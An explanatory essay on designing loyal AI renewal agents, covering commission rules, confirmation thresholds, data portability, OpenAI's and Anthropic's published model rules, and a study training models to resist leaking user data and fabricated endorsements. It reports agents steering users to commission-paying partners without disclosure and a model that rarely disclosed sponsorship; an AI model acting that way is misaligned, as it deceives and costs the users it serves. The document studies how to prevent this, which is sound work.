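The simplest way to keep commissions from influencing an agent is for its provider to refuse them. The provider then earns its money from users' fees and has no reason to prefer the partner's £510 home insurance to the rival's £480 policy. But someone with few contracts may save less than the fee. A ban that covers only payments called commissions is also easy to evade, because an insurer could instead pay the provider for marketing, buy its data or send the money to its sister company. The ban should cover anything of value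 from a company whose products the agent might choose, including payments for leaving customers with their current supplier.

Alternatively, the provider could pass the partner's £60 on to the woman, which would make the partner's policy her best choice. The provider would still need another source of income, and many American states restrict rebates of insurance commissions.

Passing on part of the commission helps less than it seems to. If the provider gives her half, the partner's policy costs her £480, the same as the rival's. But if the partner then raises both its price and its commission by £40, she pays £20 more after the rebate and the provider keeps £20 more.

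A provider could also keep its commissions but hide them from the model and the program that ranks offers. This rule is the cheapest and lets free services survive, but it is the easiest to evade. Staff who know the commissions still choose which suppliers to search and which version of the agent to keep. If only partners offer instant sign-up, ranking offers with instant sign-up higher favours them without using any commission data. The provider also earns £60 from each switch, so it still gains from switching the woman even if she saves only £5.

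Commissions may be more acceptable for some products than for others. A provider could take them on kettles but refuse them on insurance, where users find quality harder to judge. OpenAI made a similar distinction for ads when it promised to keep ChatGPT's away from "sensitive or regulated topics", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026).

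Erickson says an agent should disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or refuse to serve the user. Refusal works better for advice than for renewals. If the agent declines to handle the woman's insurance because of the £60, her old policy renews at £620, and she pays £110 more than the partner would have charged. An agent that refuses should at least tell her when the policy renews and that it hasn't looked for a better deal.

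### Choosing, renewing and checking the settings

Requiring an active choice at set-up lets the user, rather than the provider, decide the agent's most important settings. A renewal agent could ask the user how much she must save before it switches, whether it may switch or cancel without asking, and which contracts it should leave alone. It would preselect no answers and wouldn't start until she had responded.

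Asking users to choose their settings during set-up works well when their preferences differ and they tend to procrastinate, as research on retirement plans suggests. But some will abandon the set-up and end up with no agent, so the provider should ask only a few questions and use defaults for the rest.

A provider could bias the answers by listing £100, £150 and £200 as the choices for minimum savings. An empty box is harder to bias, especially if the screen shows how different answers would have changed last year's bills.

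Standing instructions can outlive their purpose, so they should expire. OpenAI (2025) applied a similar idea in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. Before booking a trip, for example, a model should agree with the user on what it may do and spend. Every such agreement needs a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new one.

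A travel agent can safely stop, but if a renewal agent stops, the £620 policy renews. Expiry should therefore end only the renewal agent's authority to act without asking. The agent should keep comparing prices and warning the user.

Users also have to notice when an instruction is about to expire. If they noticed reminders only as often as subscribers in the payment-card study thought about a subscription (an average chance of 0.18 a month), 45% would respond to at least one of three monthly reminders (1 − 0.82³). A direct question should do better, but some people would still lose instructions they wanted. A provider could also slip a higher minimum saving into the confirmation screen, so the screen should repeat the old instruction unchanged.

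A yearly report would show losses that an ordinary log doesn't. For each contract, it would list the price paid, the best comparable offer and the reason the agent rejected it. An entry might read, "Your home insurance renewed at £620. The best offer was £480, but the agent didn't take it because your minimum saving is £150. This cost you £140." The report should start with the total cost to the user and what suppliers paid the provider.

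Searching the market for every contract costs money, and many users won't read the result. Consumer groups could still collect reports from volunteers and compare agents. As in an audit, someone independent of the provider should choose which suppliers to compare, because the provider could leave out those it doesn't search.

### When the agent should ask

Requiring confirmation protects users from mistakes that are expensive or hard to undo. Ordinary program code should enforce this requirement, because a model may not follow an instruction to ask first.

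When an agent asks for approval frequently, some users stop reading the requests, so contracts renew by default. Others approve everything, a habit that OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec warned about. In both cases users stop paying attention, which is the problem the agent was meant to solve.

A rough calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the user would object to an action, L her loss if the agent takes it against her wishes, and G her gain if it takes one she wants. Let m be the chance that she doesn't answer, and c the nuisance of a message. Acting without asking costs her qL on average. Asking first and treating silence as "no" costs her

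c + m(1 − q)G

because she misses some gains she wanted.

For the switch from £620 to £480, G is £140. If q is 0.05, m is 0.5 and c is £1, asking costs her £67.50 on average. If she can undo the switch for £20, acting without asking costs £1 on average. Asking is better if a mistake would cost more than £1,350, which it might if the new insurer excluded subsidence and her house had a history of it. If constant messages raise m to 0.8, the cost of asking rises to £107.40, so trivial questions make the important ones less useful.

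Whether an agent asks for confirmation should therefore depend on what a mistake would cost, not on the purchase price. A simple spending limit can fail to do this. If the limit were £500 and no £480 offer were available, the agent would have to ask before buying the partner's £510 policy, but could let the old one renew at £620 without asking. A limit should count renewals as spending.

A provider could evade a confirmation rule by having its agent ask more questions about suppliers that pay the provider nothing. The agent should ask the same questions whichever supplier it picks, and each confirmation request should show the best offer the agent rejected.

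A cooling-off period lets the user undo an action instead of approving it in advance. The agent could arrange the new policy three weeks before the old one ends, tell her, and give her time to object. The 2025 Model Spec also favours reversible steps. In one example, a user asks for help cleaning up an inbox, and the model offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them.

Some contracts can't be undone, and an insurer may charge for the days it provided cover. A provider could also make objecting tedious, or offer a cooling-off period for switches but not for renewals. The agent should help the user reverse a switch or a renewal where the seller allows it.

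### Moving to another agent

A right to take data and instructions elsewhere would stop a provider from relying on inertia to keep its users. If a file containing the user's contracts, renewal dates, instructions and learned preferences cut the effort of switching from the equivalent of £50 to £5, the present-biased customer described earlier would leave once staying cost her more than £2.14 a month (5 × 0.3/0.7), instead of about £21. She would then leave over steering that cost her £30 a year, or £2.50 a month, provided she knew about it.

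When a user switches agents, her learned preferences are the hardest part to move. The old agent could write them out in sentences she can correct, such as "avoids insurers that are slow to pay claims". But the file might also reveal how much she is willing to pay, so the new agent should receive only what it needs. The old agent should also lose access to her accounts. A provider could obstruct the move by leaving out renewal dates or using a format that no other agent can read.

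### What developers tell their models

Many agents run on another company's model, so whose interests they serve depends partly on how that model handles instructions from the business offering the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on this.

OpenAI replaced its 2025 Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new edition has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Renewal agents face many such situations.

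*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two editions of the spec and reports that the order of authority, which ranks a business's instructions above the user's, has hardly changed. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI justified giving businesses wide latitude by arguing that those with overly restrictive rules would be less competitive. That argument works only for restrictions that users notice, so it doesn't apply to a hidden commission.

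The 2025 edition forbids a model to adopt revenue for OpenAI, or for other companies that provide language models, as a goal of its own. If a user with little money asks about a paid plan, the model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. But a model that favours partner insurers because a budgeting firm told it to is following an instruction, not adopting a goal. That instruction would outrank the user's request for the cheapest policy unless it broke a higher rule, such as the ban on breaking the law.

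The 2026 edition also weakens the formal status of the rule to limit side effects, such as unwanted spending. Previously, no business or user could override it. Mowshowitz reports that it is now a user-level default, though he relays an AI model's view that little changes in practice. Under the 2025 definitions, both businesses and users could explicitly override such a default.

Mowshowitz quotes another passage that tells the model to help people consider what they might regret, but not to treat a decision it predicts they will make as one they have already made. An agent that expects a woman to give up her unused gym membership should therefore ask her before cancelling it.

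The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against those users. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should not deceive them in ways that harm their interests. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

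As written, Anthropic's text protects the woman better than OpenAI's. It rules out telling her that £510 is the lowest price when the model can see the £480 offer, and arguably also rules out ranking the partner first without telling her. OpenAI's commitment to honesty should prevent the false statement too, but its order of authority leaves more room for the undisclosed ranking.

Models don't always follow these documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In the flight experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, released before the January constitution, rarely disclosed sponsorship. A clear request from the user can help more than you would expect from the order of authority. In the replication, asking for the cheapest flight nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations.

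### Training an agent to protect its user

A developer can also train a model to act loyally. *Loyal Agents*, a paper from September 2026, does this to keep agents from giving away private information that the other side can exploit or letting manipulative claims change a decision. It uses 8,161 of its cases for training and 1,041 for the final test.

In the first kind of case, the model might negotiate a rent without revealing the user's maximum. It writes several replies to the same message. For each one, a second model playing the other side tries to infer the private facts from the conversation alone. A judge compares its guesses with the truth, and the reply earns

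reward = U − 0.5L

where U measures progress on the user's task, and L is the share of private information the other side could recover, with more harmful facts counting for more. Both run from 0 to 1. A reply that makes good progress (0.67) but reveals half of the information earns 0.42. A refusal that reveals nothing and achieves nothing earns 0, so the model can't do well by staying silent. Training then makes replies that scored above their group's average more likely.

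In the second kind of case, the model reads genuine evidence mixed with material such as fabricated endorsements, then chooses between options. It scores between 0.5 and 1 for the right choice, depending on how well genuine evidence supports its reasons, and between −1 and −0.5 for a wrong one.

The researchers trained three small models. The table shows their results before and after training and, for comparison, the results of two commercial models that didn't get this training.

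| Model | Private information leaked | Progress on the task | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% → 19% | 52% → 60% | 54% → 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% → 6% | 58% → 63% | 59% → 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57% → 13% | 51% → 62% | 52% → 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 65% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 66% | 88% |

The trained models leaked less without becoming less useful or lying more. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, at similar rates before and after training. Most of the reduction in leaks remained when the models faced a different opponent. Training Qwen3-4B on mathematics did not consistently make it more loyal.

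A prompt asking for loyalty was less reliable than training. It nearly halved Llama's leaks but barely changed Marin's. For Qwen3-4B, however, the prompt raised correct decisions to 73%, more than training did.

These results are encouraging for agents that deal with sellers, but none of the tests made the provider the opponent. Developers could use the same method to teach a model to resist a business's commercial hints, but they would have to decide which evidence the model may rely on. If the approved list of insurers left out the rival, the £510 policy would count as the correct answer, and training would reward the agent for choosing it.

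### Loyalty by design

Consumer Reports uses the phrase "loyalty by design" for making the whole service loyal, not just the model. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* starts from the law of agency and points out that software alone can't carry a human agent's obligations. It therefore treats the agent and the organisation that runs it as a single system, which needs guarantees at five levels:

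- The organisation's governance puts consumers' interests first.
- It uses their data only for their benefit.
- Its instructions and tools keep the agent to their goals and free of conflicts of interest.
- Communication with other agents makes clear what the agent may do.
- Identity checks and payments are secure.

This approach helps because a safeguard at one level may not prevent a failure at another. Bylaws that ban commissions won't stop an agent from revealing the user's maximum price to a seller, and a loyal model can't pick the £480 policy if its tools search only partners' policies.

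Consumer Reports is also working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on early principles for how agents should disclose incentives, manage conflicts of interest and let users move their preferences. The principles would also require developers to evaluate agents by measurable results for consumers. They overlap with several of the rules above but remain broad. "Managing" a conflict could mean refusing a commission or merely mentioning it, and two agents could follow the same principles yet treat an unanswered message in opposite ways.

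### Default settings for a renewal agent

The defaults below apply these rules to an agent that handles insurance, household contracts and subscriptions. The numbers are starting points, and a provider should change them if they turn out to cost users money.

| Setting | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from suppliers | Refuse them | The provider gains nothing from a worse choice |
| Search | Whole market, six weeks before renewal, listing any suppliers left out | Leaves time to ask, remind and undo |
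| Authority to switch or cancel unasked | None until the user chooses at set-up | Users differ in how much control they want |
| Minimum saving | £20 a year after all costs, unless the user picks another figure | Catches most losses but skips changes not worth the paperwork |
| Reversible switch to equal cover, with authority | Switch, tell the user and offer to undo it | A missed saving usually costs more than a rare mistake |
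| Switch that is hard to undo or reduces cover | Ask twice; if there is no answer, renew | A mistake could cost thousands |
| Subscription unused for two months | Ask; if there is no answer, cancel only with authority and if the user can rejoin on the same terms | Stops waste without losing a good deal |
| Messages | One summary a month, plus urgent or costly decisions | Saves attention for what matters |
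| Standing instructions | After a year, ask before acting on them, but keep searching | Old instructions may no longer fit |
| Yearly report | Every renewal, the best rejected offer and the reason | Makes the cost of inaction visible |
| Leaving | Free export of contracts, dates, instructions and preferences; old access ends | Makes it easier to leave a bad agent |

The most debatable default is switching suppliers without new approval, because it gives the agent the most power. This default is reasonable only if the provider takes nothing from suppliers. A provider that keeps commissions should have to ask before every switch and show the best offer it rejected, even though some users won't answer and will miss savings.
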